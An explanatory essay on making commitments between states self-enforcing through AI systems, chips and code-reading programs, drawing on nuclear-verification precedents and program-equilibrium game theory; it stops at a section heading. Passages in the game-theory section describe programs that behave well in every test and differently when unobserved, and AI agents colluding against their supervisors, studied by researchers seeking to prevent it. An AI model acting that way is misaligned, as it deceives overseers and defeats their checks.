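# Using AI systems and hardware to make commitments between states self-enforcing

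## Why states' promises fail and what a self-enforcing one would have to do

A self-enforcing commitment between states is a promise that holds whatever the government later wants, because breaking it is impossible or automatically does the state more harm than good. Ordinary treaties tend to last only as long as each party would rather keep them than break them, because no higher authority can compel governments to keep their word. Researchers have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) and the hardware it runs on to make stronger promises. Their proposals include building an agreement's rules into chips, having AI agents refuse orders that breach a treaty, having two rivals jointly build an AI system to police their deal, and placing computing power where a rival could destroy it. The researchers most want a state that is pulling ahead in AI to be able to make a binding promise not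 to use its lead to dominate the others.

### The commitment problem

The difficulty with such a promise is much older than AI. A commitment problem exists when both sides prefer a deal to conflict, but the deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing will prevent that side from doing so. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examined why states fight instead of settling. War destroys lives and wealth, so some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting. Sometimes states fail to settle because each bluffs about its strength or resolve and the other guesses wrong. But Fearon showed that bargaining can also fail between states that understand each other perfectly.

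His simplest case has two gunslingers and no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise peace. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because the usual strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then retaliating works only if the victim survives.

Fearon thinks that a slower version, in which one state is rising and the other declining, has mattered more between states. A model in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows the logic. Suppose, with invented figures, that two states share a territory that yields 100 units of income a year. The rising state would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 70 per cent chance next year. The winner keeps everything for good, but the fighting destroys a fifth of the income. If they fight today, the declining state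 can expect 56 units a year (70 per cent of the remaining 80) and the rising state 24. Both would do better with a permanent split of 66 to 34.

But the split will not last. From next year the rising state could expect 56 units a year from a war, so it will demand at least that much, leaving the declining state at most 44. The rising state can try to prevent an attack by handing over all 100 units in the first year. Over five years this gives the declining state at most 276 units, against an expected 280 from attacking immediately, and the gap widens with every further year. A declining state that looks that far ahead therefore attacks, even though both sides could have done better without a war.

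For states that care enough about the future, Powell finds that war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which exceeds 0.2. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, any jump of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half, no jump is large enough. War is also more likely when the rise is sudden, because the rising state then has hardly any years in which to pay its rival not to attack.

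A declining state may go to war even when neither side is aggressive and it does not expect to be attacked. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders watched Russian military power grow and worried about what Russia would then do in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising to hold back there, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." He adds that the fear of Russian growth probably did not cause the war by itself, but it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

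His model also includes two ways to avoid war. The rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength, and may want to because this prevents an attack. Or the declining state can bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms. Its bargaining position then never weakens, so it has no need to fight now. Most of the AI proposals take one of these two approaches, either limiting what the stronger side can do with its AI or making the weaker side's response automatic.

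A state that limits its own strength can also expose itself to further demands. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders expected Stalin to use the gain to press for more. A state that hands over part of its AI capacity could face the same problem, so a mechanism may have to bind the state that receives a concession as well as the one that makes it.

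### Why AI sharpens the problem

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, mostly supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run or alter the model. A state with more compute and better models could quickly pull ahead of its rivals, because AI systems already help develop their successors and a small lead may compound.

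*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to a United States in this position. It considers AI systems that outperform people at most mental work, which might let their owner design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that a state could impose its will on all rivals without serious risk to itself. Gaining one would be, in Powell's terms, a very large and possibly very fast jump in power.

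The second reason is that the punishment for breaking a promise may be too weak. When a government breaks its word, other states ordinarily trust it less, and its own voters may object. Patell and Guest doubt that either consequence would matter much here. Other states can punish a cheat only if they still have some leverage over it in later dealings, and they may have none over a state with overwhelming power. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if their country gained by it. The threat of losing a deposit could also weaken, because a sum that looks enormous today could look trivial after AI has multiplied the economy. Patell and Guest think a ruined reputation would do a government some harm, but too little to enforce the promise alone, since the penalty would have to exceed whatever an aggressive government hoped to gain.

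Intentions can also change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once domination becomes possible. So even a rival convinced that today's government means well would have reason to worry.

People disagree about how much of this will happen. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a significant risk of war before any one state reaches superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems. Fearon is less worried. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a massive AI lead would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or defend itself perfectly against one. Nobody could test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems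 from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, war between nuclear powers stays so destructive that the motive for a preventive attack largely disappears, as it does in Powell's formula when d is large.

That is a strong argument about what AI can do, but leaders may not believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence. But according to Patell and Guest, a rival needs less reassurance to hold back if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or that the leading state would abuse one. And if it expects to catch up in a few years, the promise only has to last that long. An imperfect mechanism could therefore be worth having.

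### Stating, verifying, punishing and preventing

Discussions of AI agreements often conflate four things that can exist separately. A state can promise not to train AI models above a certain size. Its rivals can verify whether it keeps the promise. Someone can punish a breach. Or a device can make a breach impossible, for example by stopping the chips from carrying out so large a training run.

A promise is easy to state and can amount to little, as an episode from November 2026 shows. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. The Chinese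 news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. No written statement after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, it is hard to say what would count as a breach, let alone detect one.

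Verification needs evidence that a rival can check for itself. One such form of evidence is attestation, a signed statement from a chip that identifies its hardware and the software it is running. Attestation can expose a forbidden training run but not stop one. AI is awkward to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

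The gunslingers' sheriff would provide punishment. Punishment may depend on someone's decision after a promise is broken, in which case the victim has to be willing and able to act, or it may follow automatically. Only automatic punishment counts as self-enforcing.

Patell and Guest coined the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action taken now that prevents a breach altogether by removing a later option, such as attacking a rival. They see two ways to build one into AI. The systems could lack the dangerous abilities, or they could refuse to use them even when their own operators ask. The second way depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and respects the limits its designers intended. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, describes alignment as an unsolved problem, and Patell and Guest add that anyone with access to a model's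 weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

Prevention still requires verification, because a guarantee reassures a rival only if the rival believes in it. That belief depends on two conditions that are hard to check. As Patell and Guest explain, the rival must be confident that the AI systems it knows about carry the guarantee and that no powerful systems exist that it does not know about.

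As of late November 2026, no state has bound itself to another through an AI system or an AI chip. So far, the United States and China have mostly just agreed to talk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That accord commits its ten signatories to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but it is a declaration with no technical device to enforce it. American limits on which chips China may buy play a large part in the rivalry, but they restrain the buyer and leave Washington free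 to tighten or loosen them as it likes. The working examples of states binding themselves with hardware come from nuclear agreements.

### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

If the two gunslingers agree to fit locks to their guns, whether either of them is safer depends on the details. The same details determine whether using chips and AI agents to enforce commitments makes states safer.

A self-enforcing promise has to keep the promising state from removing the enforcement mechanism later. A mechanism that withstands today's tools may not withstand next year's, and the state expects to be far more capable by then, with AI systems to help it. The state may not even have to break the mechanism, because a guarantee built into today's system does not bind the system that replaces it (the succession problem). Patell and Guest discuss one remedy, in which each AI system would refuse to help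 build a successor that lacks the guarantee. They expect this to be extremely hard to engineer, and they worry that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

A self-enforcing commitment would have to cover everything that matters, not only what the state declares. A state might keep undeclared compute, meaning chips outside the agreed mechanism. A less obvious gap is that a permitted AI system might help invent a weapon that works without any AI. Patell and Guest point out that a guarantee that also ruled out such help could block a great deal of useful science.

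A self-enforcing commitment still requires each state to trust whoever designs, makes and updates the mechanism. Designers and manufacturers can leave hidden ways in, and whoever controls software updates can change the rules after both sides have signed. A state may prefer trusting a chip maker to trusting a rival government, but only if the chip maker does not answer to that government.

A self-enforcing mechanism can also fail. It might still restrain a state that needs to defend itself against a third state. It can miss a real breach, or it can shut down a data centre or trigger a penalty when nobody has cheated, and in a crisis the other side may not believe this was an accident. The natural safeguard is to let a person overrule the system, but the promising state could use an override to break its promise, and a rival given control of it could use it for purposes the agreement never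 mentioned.

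## Locks, jointly built instruments and automatic sanctions in nuclear agreements

Governments have tried for decades to control nuclear weapons with devices and rules that do not depend on good intentions. Three of these efforts resemble the AI proposals: coded locks on American weapons in Europe, measuring instruments that two states build together, and a rule that brings back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council votes to stop it. The locks and the sanctions rule have been through real crises, but the instruments have been used only in rehearsals.

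### Two keys and a code

In 1958 the United States began stationing intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union, in allied countries. It eventually placed 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. Royal Air Force crews ran the Thors, while American officers controlled the warheads. A nuclear launch required the British to turn a key that started the launch and the Americans to turn one that armed the warhead. The Jupiters were under similar joint control.

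Britain therefore had a real veto over the Thors, but the United States could still attack the Soviet Union from elsewhere with its own bombers, submarines and missiles, which needed no British key. An AI agreement that covered only some of a state's data centres would similarly leave the others unrestricted.

The keys also gave the United States little protection against the ally itself. An American officer on a foreign base could not do much if the soldiers around him decided to take the weapon. Allied fighter-bombers on alert raised the same worry, and the congressional committee on atomic energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs they carried, according to archive notes in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. President Kennedy also had legal doubts, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. He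 and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to European allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks.

The permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. American officials wanted it to stop "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", in phrases that the National Security Archive quotes. Early versions were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones used longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The advantage over a key is that the code can be kept elsewhere, so someone who captures the base and everyone on it still cannot fire the weapon, at least until skilled engineers have had time to work around the lock or rebuild the bomb.

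Kennedy ordered locks on all the nuclear weapons sent to NATO, though the options paper attached to his order included the option of locking only those meant for allied forces. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covers weapons "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces," so American officers needed the code just as allied officers did.

But the American government kept the codes, so the locks never bound it. They could reassure Moscow that no rogue officer or impatient ally would start a war with these weapons, but not that a president wouldn't. To give that assurance, Washington would have had to hand the Soviet Union or some third party a share of the code for every weapon that mattered, which Kennedy's order did not do.

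Leaders still relied on ordinary orders as well as hardware. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy wanted the American personnel at the Jupiter bases in Turkey not to fire without his personal authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* reports that he told the Pentagon official Paul Nitze to make sure the military chiefs issued this order, and asked him two days later whether he had done so.

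The following April, the US Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) reports that the Turkish military was reluctant and needed special incentives to cooperate. Turkey had shared control of the missiles but never had a right to keep them. A state that relies on hardware supplied by another state has to consider that the supplier may want it back.

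### Instruments that neither side has to take on faith

A rival without the codes needs another way to check what a state is doing with its weapons. Suppose a treaty requires a country to take apart a hundred warheads. Inspectors need to know that the objects entering the workshop are real warheads. A radiation detector could help, but its full reading would also reveal secrets about the design. If the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, showing them the full reading could breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

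An information barrier is a device that stands between the detector and the inspector. As NORSAR's *Scientific Report 1-2012* (2012) explains, the device compares the measurements with criteria chosen beforehand and shows only a pass or a fail. The criteria might be that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that there is more than an agreed amount of it. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative but never put the system into use. Britain and Norway began developing their own barrier in 2007.

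A box with one green light is easy to rig. The host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the full reading, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch turns the light green whatever is in the container. Either side could reassure itself by building the box alone, but the other side would then worry more. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* states that both parties must fully trust the box, known as an information barrier, for verification to work.

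Britain and Norway designed their device jointly and kept it simple, so that experts from both countries could understand all of it. The physical device might still differ from the design, because whoever built it or kept it overnight could have altered it.

Random selection is meant to address this problem. The host supplies several identical units, and the inspector picks one to use on the warhead and takes some of the others home to dismantle. The unit used on the warhead may contain secrets, so it has to stay behind. The inspector never opens it and has to judge it by the others.

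A hypothetical example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the host supplies ten units, and the inspector uses one and dismantles four. If the host rigs one unit, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector uses it. Rigging more units raises the chance that the inspector uses a rigged one, but also the chance that the inspector dismantles one. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it an 11 per cent chance that the inspector uses a rigged unit and dismantles only honest ones. If it rigs five, that chance drops to 2 per cent.

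The calculation assumes that the inspector would recognise a rigged unit after opening it. If all ten contain the same doctored component and nobody can spot it, picking at random achieves nothing. This problem is harder for the sealed enclosures that some researchers propose for AI chips, because experts can hope to examine every part of a simple barrier, but an advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

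Britain and Norway also rehearsed the inspections in 2008 and 2009. To avoid passing on real secrets, Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. The warhead was a mock-up containing cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium or uranium (UK government, *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*).

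In 2010 the two countries swapped roles and spent the first day negotiating. The inspectors wanted detailed information, access to the buildings and measurements to confirm what the host had declared. The host wanted to reveal as little as possible and insisted on supplying and operating the equipment itself. But it agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to slides the UK government (2012) presented to a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This bargain is probably realistic, because a state with serious secrets is unlikely to let a rival's machine near them. The rival therefore has to get its assurance from choosing and examining the host's machines.

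The United States and Britain ran a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011 to see how two nuclear powers could check on each other. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two teams played the invented countries of Tachonia and Avalonia. They negotiated which instruments to use, then how to use them. The exercise ended with a visit to verify the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead.

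These exercises show that the procedures are workable between close allies with no reason to cheat, but they are much weaker evidence that the procedures would work between enemies. Even between these allies, the work was "a process of building trust and cooperation," as the UK government (2010) put it in a joint paper with Norway. No arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a warhead. A pass also means only that an object met the criteria, so a barrier that checks for a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium would pass a lump of it that had never been in a weapon.

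### Sanctions that return unless the Council stops them

An inspector who finds a violation still needs somebody to do something about it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make that part automatic. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The obvious weakness was that Russia or China could veto any later attempt to punish Iran for cheating. The Security Council's Resolution 2231 got round this with a rule known as the snapback. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and the rule works as follows:

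1. Any state in the deal can notify the Council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance." It does not need a finding from a court or an inspector.
2. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. Like other substantive resolutions, this one needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.
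4. If it fails, the provisions of all six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. Iran escapes only if the Council decides otherwise or the complaining state reports in time that the problem is solved.

The third step made the rule effective because a permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief, and a member that wanted to protect Iran could not veto their return.

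The rule was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council would close the Iranian file for good unless a state had used the snapback first. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany gave notice to start the snapback. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, dealt with its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations, but in their view Iran did not engage seriously. The deadline gave them a reason to act while they still could, which is a drawback of any automatic penalty that expires.

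On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

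So far the rule had worked as written. Russia and China, both permanent members, opposed the sanctions and could not stop them. They then refused to accept the result, although both had voted for the rule in 2015. They argued that the three European states had no right to invoke it, so Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October, ending the sanctions. The Europeans replied that the resolution requires only a notice from a state that believes there has been a serious breach. Resolution 2231 provides no binding way to settle whether a notice is valid.

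The dispute moved to the committee that oversees the sanctions. The committee adopts its reports by consensus, so Russia and China could obstruct the sanctions there after failing to block them in the Council. *Iran* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, covers the committee's first nine months. The committee held no meetings and did not approve an American update to the sanctions list or the eight experts the UN had proposed to monitor compliance. It received 13 requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets, which suggests that some people took the sanctions seriously enough to ask permission. Each time, Russia and China wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee.

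In September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but the proposal was an ordinary resolution, so Russia and China were able to veto it. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) notes that the experts proposed for the revived panel had never been approved.

Governments now act on conflicting views of whether the UN sanctions on Iran are legally in force. In November 2026 the G7 countries again promised to implement the restored sanctions, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026). Russia's ambassador had told the Council in September that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances," according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*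 (2026). American officials say that Russia breached the arms embargo by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The accusation comes from an adversary, and the panel that should have investigated it does not exist. Washington has since pushed for a new multilateral UN body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

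The snapback restored UN sanctions that Russia or China could otherwise have vetoed. Governments that want to enforce them have a legal basis, and those that refuse have to do so openly. But only the legal change was automatic, and governments still had to decide whether to freeze an account, turn back a shipment or publish a violation.

The snapback also did not bring Iran back into compliance. France told the Council that Iran had been breaking the deal since 2019, even though its opponents could have used the snapback throughout that time. One likely reason is that a penalty that takes away a benefit works only while there is a benefit to lose. China's delegate argued that American sanctions had already deprived Iran of the economic gains it had been promised. The penalty also could not be scaled, since the rule restored all the earlier UN sanctions at once. Iran had warned in 2015 that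 it would treat a snapback as grounds to stop honouring the deal, and after the snapback it moved to suspend its latest agreement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Inspectors had already lost access to Iran's nuclear sites after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, so the snapback does not fully explain their continuing lack of access.

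### What can outlast goodwill

A permissive action link can keep working even if relations between allies break down completely, because it depends only on one government keeping the code secret. This reliance on a single government also makes it useless as a promise to a rival.

An information barrier can give both sides an accurate result even if they distrust each other, but only if the host lets inspectors in to use it. A host that changes its mind can refuse them entry without having to defeat the device, and the inspectors then learn only that they were refused. For AI, this is a reason to install devices before relations deteriorate and to have them keep reporting without a new invitation.

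The snapback could restore sanctions on paper after the goodwill of 2015 had faded, but the sanctions had an effect only if states were willing to enforce them. Penalties that automatically damage a state's own AI assets, one of the more speculative ideas in Patell and Guest, would avoid that dependence because no committee would have to carry them out. But they would also leave no equivalent of the 30 days in which Iran and its critics could still have reached a settlement, and no chance to object that the trigger was invalid before the damage was done.

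## Commitments written in code: what game theory shows

Diplomats could argue over what triggered the snapback because its rules were written in words. A rule written as a computer program leaves less room for argument, since anyone with the code can run it and see what it does. Game theorists have shown that players who would otherwise betray each other can cooperate, even if they meet only once, when they hand their decisions to programs that can read each other's code. But this result rests on assumptions that states would struggle to meet, and the same technique can also make threats credible.

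### Two programs that read each other

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives a simple version in AXRP's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview. Two strangers can each either take $1 or give the other $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one gives, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing. Taking earns a player $1 more than giving, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both take. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

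Now suppose each player submits a program to make the choice, and each program receives the other's text before choosing. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The idea goes back to at least 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets $3. If only one player submits it, the texts differ, so that program defects and the other player gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching to a different program, so the pair of programs is stable.

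Ordinary players cannot get this result by talking, because someone who promises to cooperate if the other does can still change their mind and take the extra dollar. The program also checks before anyone moves, so it would help even Fearon's gunslingers.

The same method works for the rising and declining states in the earlier example. Each could submit a program that permanently keeps to the 66–34 split if the other program is identical, and otherwise attacks at once. Neither state could then gain by submitting a different program.

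The method makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that mutual defection also remains stable, because if one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too. Governments would still have to agree on which programs to run.

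They could also end up with a very unequal bargain. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the dollar game, that minimum is $1. Oesterheld describes a case in which one player always cooperates and averages $1.80, while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time and averages $3.40. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would otherwise always defect.

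### Loosening the match

Exact matching fails over trivial differences. If one programmer typed an extra space, or wrote "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", the two programs would defect against each other even though they meant the same thing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such arrangements "extremely fragile". Even if states negotiated the code word by word, as they do with treaties, a security patch to one side's program would end the cooperation.

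One repair is for each program to run the other and copy its choice, but then A runs B, which runs A, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5 per cent. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after 19 rounds on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program before it copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

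A player whose program always defects gains little from the randomness. They get $4 in 5 per cent of games and $1 in the rest, an average of $1.15, compared with $3 for cooperating.

With three players, each simulation has to run two more, so simulations multiply faster than the random stops can end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program control the random numbers it feeds into its simulations, so that each simulation runs fewer rounds than the one that started it. If all the programs also share a source of random numbers, they can sustain almost every bargain that exact matching can. Without a shared source, they cannot sustain some of those bargains.

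A program could instead look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and defect if it finds none. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each is trying to prove something about the other's search. The opposite rule, to cooperate unless there is proof that the other will defect, sounds more generous, but two programs that follow it defect against each other because the expectation of defection is self-fulfilling. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when a program with this second rule meets one with the first, it cooperates and the other defects. Officials who drafted such rules by intuition could easily get the opposite of what they wanted.

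### What states would have to provide

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions can also work like readable programs, since one company can read another's bylaws. Oesterheld told AXRP that a country's constitution, or a policy of never negotiating with terrorists, is a little like its source code. But the results of Critch and colleagues require each side to see the other's "true operating procedures", and governments keep many of theirs secret.

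A state would have to prove that the program it shows is the one it runs. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without being noticed, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the dollar game, both players would take. Testing a rival's program from the outside does not solve this, because the program could behave well in every test and differently whenever it can tell that it is not being tested. Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations in which programs had only partial information about each other, and more information led to more cooperation. They were looking for ways to prevent cooperation, because they worry about AI agents colluding against the people who supervise them.

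Attestation by a chip could help show which program is running. But the rival would still need to know what that program will do, and nobody can read a modern AI model's weights like a list of rules. Anni Leskelä of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, doubts that advanced AI systems will be transparent enough for this approach. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that researchers still cannot explain most of what happens in the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons.

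A state can simulate a rival's program without understanding it, but it needs a copy to run. A government would be reluctant to hand over a system that revealed its military plans. Similarly, Oesterheld points out that trading firms do not want to show each other how their algorithms work, because they compete for the same money.

The program would also have to control every action that matters. In the dollar game, a player can only give or take. A government could let a program restrict its declared data centres and still order an attack by other means, just as the United States had bombers that needed no British key. Similarly, Leskelä points out that even if a simple physical device is reliable, whoever set it up may have arranged everything around it to allow cheating.

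The state must also be unable to replace the program after its rival has relied on it. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it would want to delete the program that holds it to the split. The declining state can foresee this, so unless something other than the program prevents the deletion, it has the same reason to attack now as it would without the program.

### Smart contracts

The closest working example is the smart contract, a program that holds digital assets and pays them out under fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check, so no single owner can quietly alter the record. Sun, Crapis and colleagues report in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that commitment devices of this kind already coordinate algorithms that face hostile opponents, with millions to billions of dollars at stake.

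Suppose two states each lock $10 billion in a smart contract. After a year, the contract returns both deposits unless one state has exceeded an agreed limit on AI training, in which case the other state gets both. Both governments can read the code, and the computers on the network all run the same version. If the programmers left no way to change the contract or withdraw early, neither government can take its deposit back on its own. For the money itself, the contract comes close to what game theory requires of a commitment.

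But the contract controls only the $20 billion. It cannot stop a training run, and it cannot detect one either. Someone has to report the breach in a form that the contract accepts. Programmers call a source of such reports an oracle, and the choice of oracle brings back much of the original problem:

- If one inspectorate makes the report, either state could try to bribe or hack it.
- If both states have to confirm a breach, the guilty one can refuse.
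- If either state can report a breach alone, it can take the other's deposit with a false accusation.

A smart contract would pay out despite objections like those Russia and China raised to the snapback, even if they were correct.

The people who run the network can also harm a contract's users, even if its code is flawless. Sun and colleagues base their security warnings on "maximal extractable value", the profit someone can make by choosing which transactions to include in a blockchain and in what order.

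### Threats and races to commit

A state that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, notes that conditional commitments can support either. For example, a state could build a system that will attack a rival's power grid unless the rival gives up some territory, and then truthfully say that it cannot call off the attack.

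The dollar game shows how much the first player to commit can take. Suppose that player irrevocably submits a program that cooperates 34 per cent of the time if the other player always cooperates, and always defects if not. The other player averages $1.02 by always cooperating and at most $1 by doing anything else. A selfish player therefore always cooperates, and the first player averages $3.66.

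Both players therefore want to commit first. According to the "commitment races" argument, this could push states or AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought through the consequences. If both players rush to commit to incompatible demands, both programs defect. Similarly, in a game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw theirs out at about the same time, they crash.

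Leskelä replies that threats may often be harder to make credible than promises. If verifying a commitment takes effort, someone who expects to benefit from it will make that effort, but the target of a threat can refuse to. A kidnapper, she points out, could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

This reply is weakest for military threats, because a rival's intelligence services would probably study a threatening system even without an invitation from its owner. Leskelä also makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which are better suited to destructive threats than to complicated bargains. Her example is Soviet systems that could trigger nuclear retaliation from sensor readings with minimal human involvement. Such devices can also go wrong, and Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have contributed to mistaken near-launches.

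The target of a threat can also bind itself. If a state has visibly committed never to give in, a rival has little to gain by threatening it. The response can also be partial. Against a greedy program that cooperates 60 per cent of the time whatever the other player does, a player could cooperate 85 per cent of the time. The greedy program would then average $2.95, slightly less than the $3 available from a fair deal. But if the other side has already committed irrevocably to an all-or-nothing demand, refusing it hurts both players. The target therefore has to commit before the threat is made, which gives states another reason to hurry.

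A better remedy is a commitment that takes effect only when others have made it too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The promise applies only once enough states have joined, so a state that signs early does not bind itself alone. An AI agreement could similarly start only after both sides had installed and checked their systems. Neither government could then use the shared mechanism to impose terms the other had not accepted. But they would still have to bargain over those terms, and either could build a separate device for making threats.

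## How large a penalty would have to be: a 2026 study of American restraint

The $10 billion penalty in the smart contract example deters a state from cheating only if cheating is worth less than that, and a government that could dominate all its rivals would probably expect to gain far more. Patell and Guest modelled how large the penalty would have to be for the United States, which they think may acquire powerful AI well before other countries. They asked how it could convince its adversaries that it would not then threaten their survival, a strategy they call "restraint".

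The United States could practise restraint in this sense without slowing down or letting rivals keep up, even if it became overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve America's own interests, because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won.

Private companies are building the most capable American systems, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would reassure anyone. The government could buy the technology or work more closely with the companies, and rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat humans at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

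### Power shift and type shift

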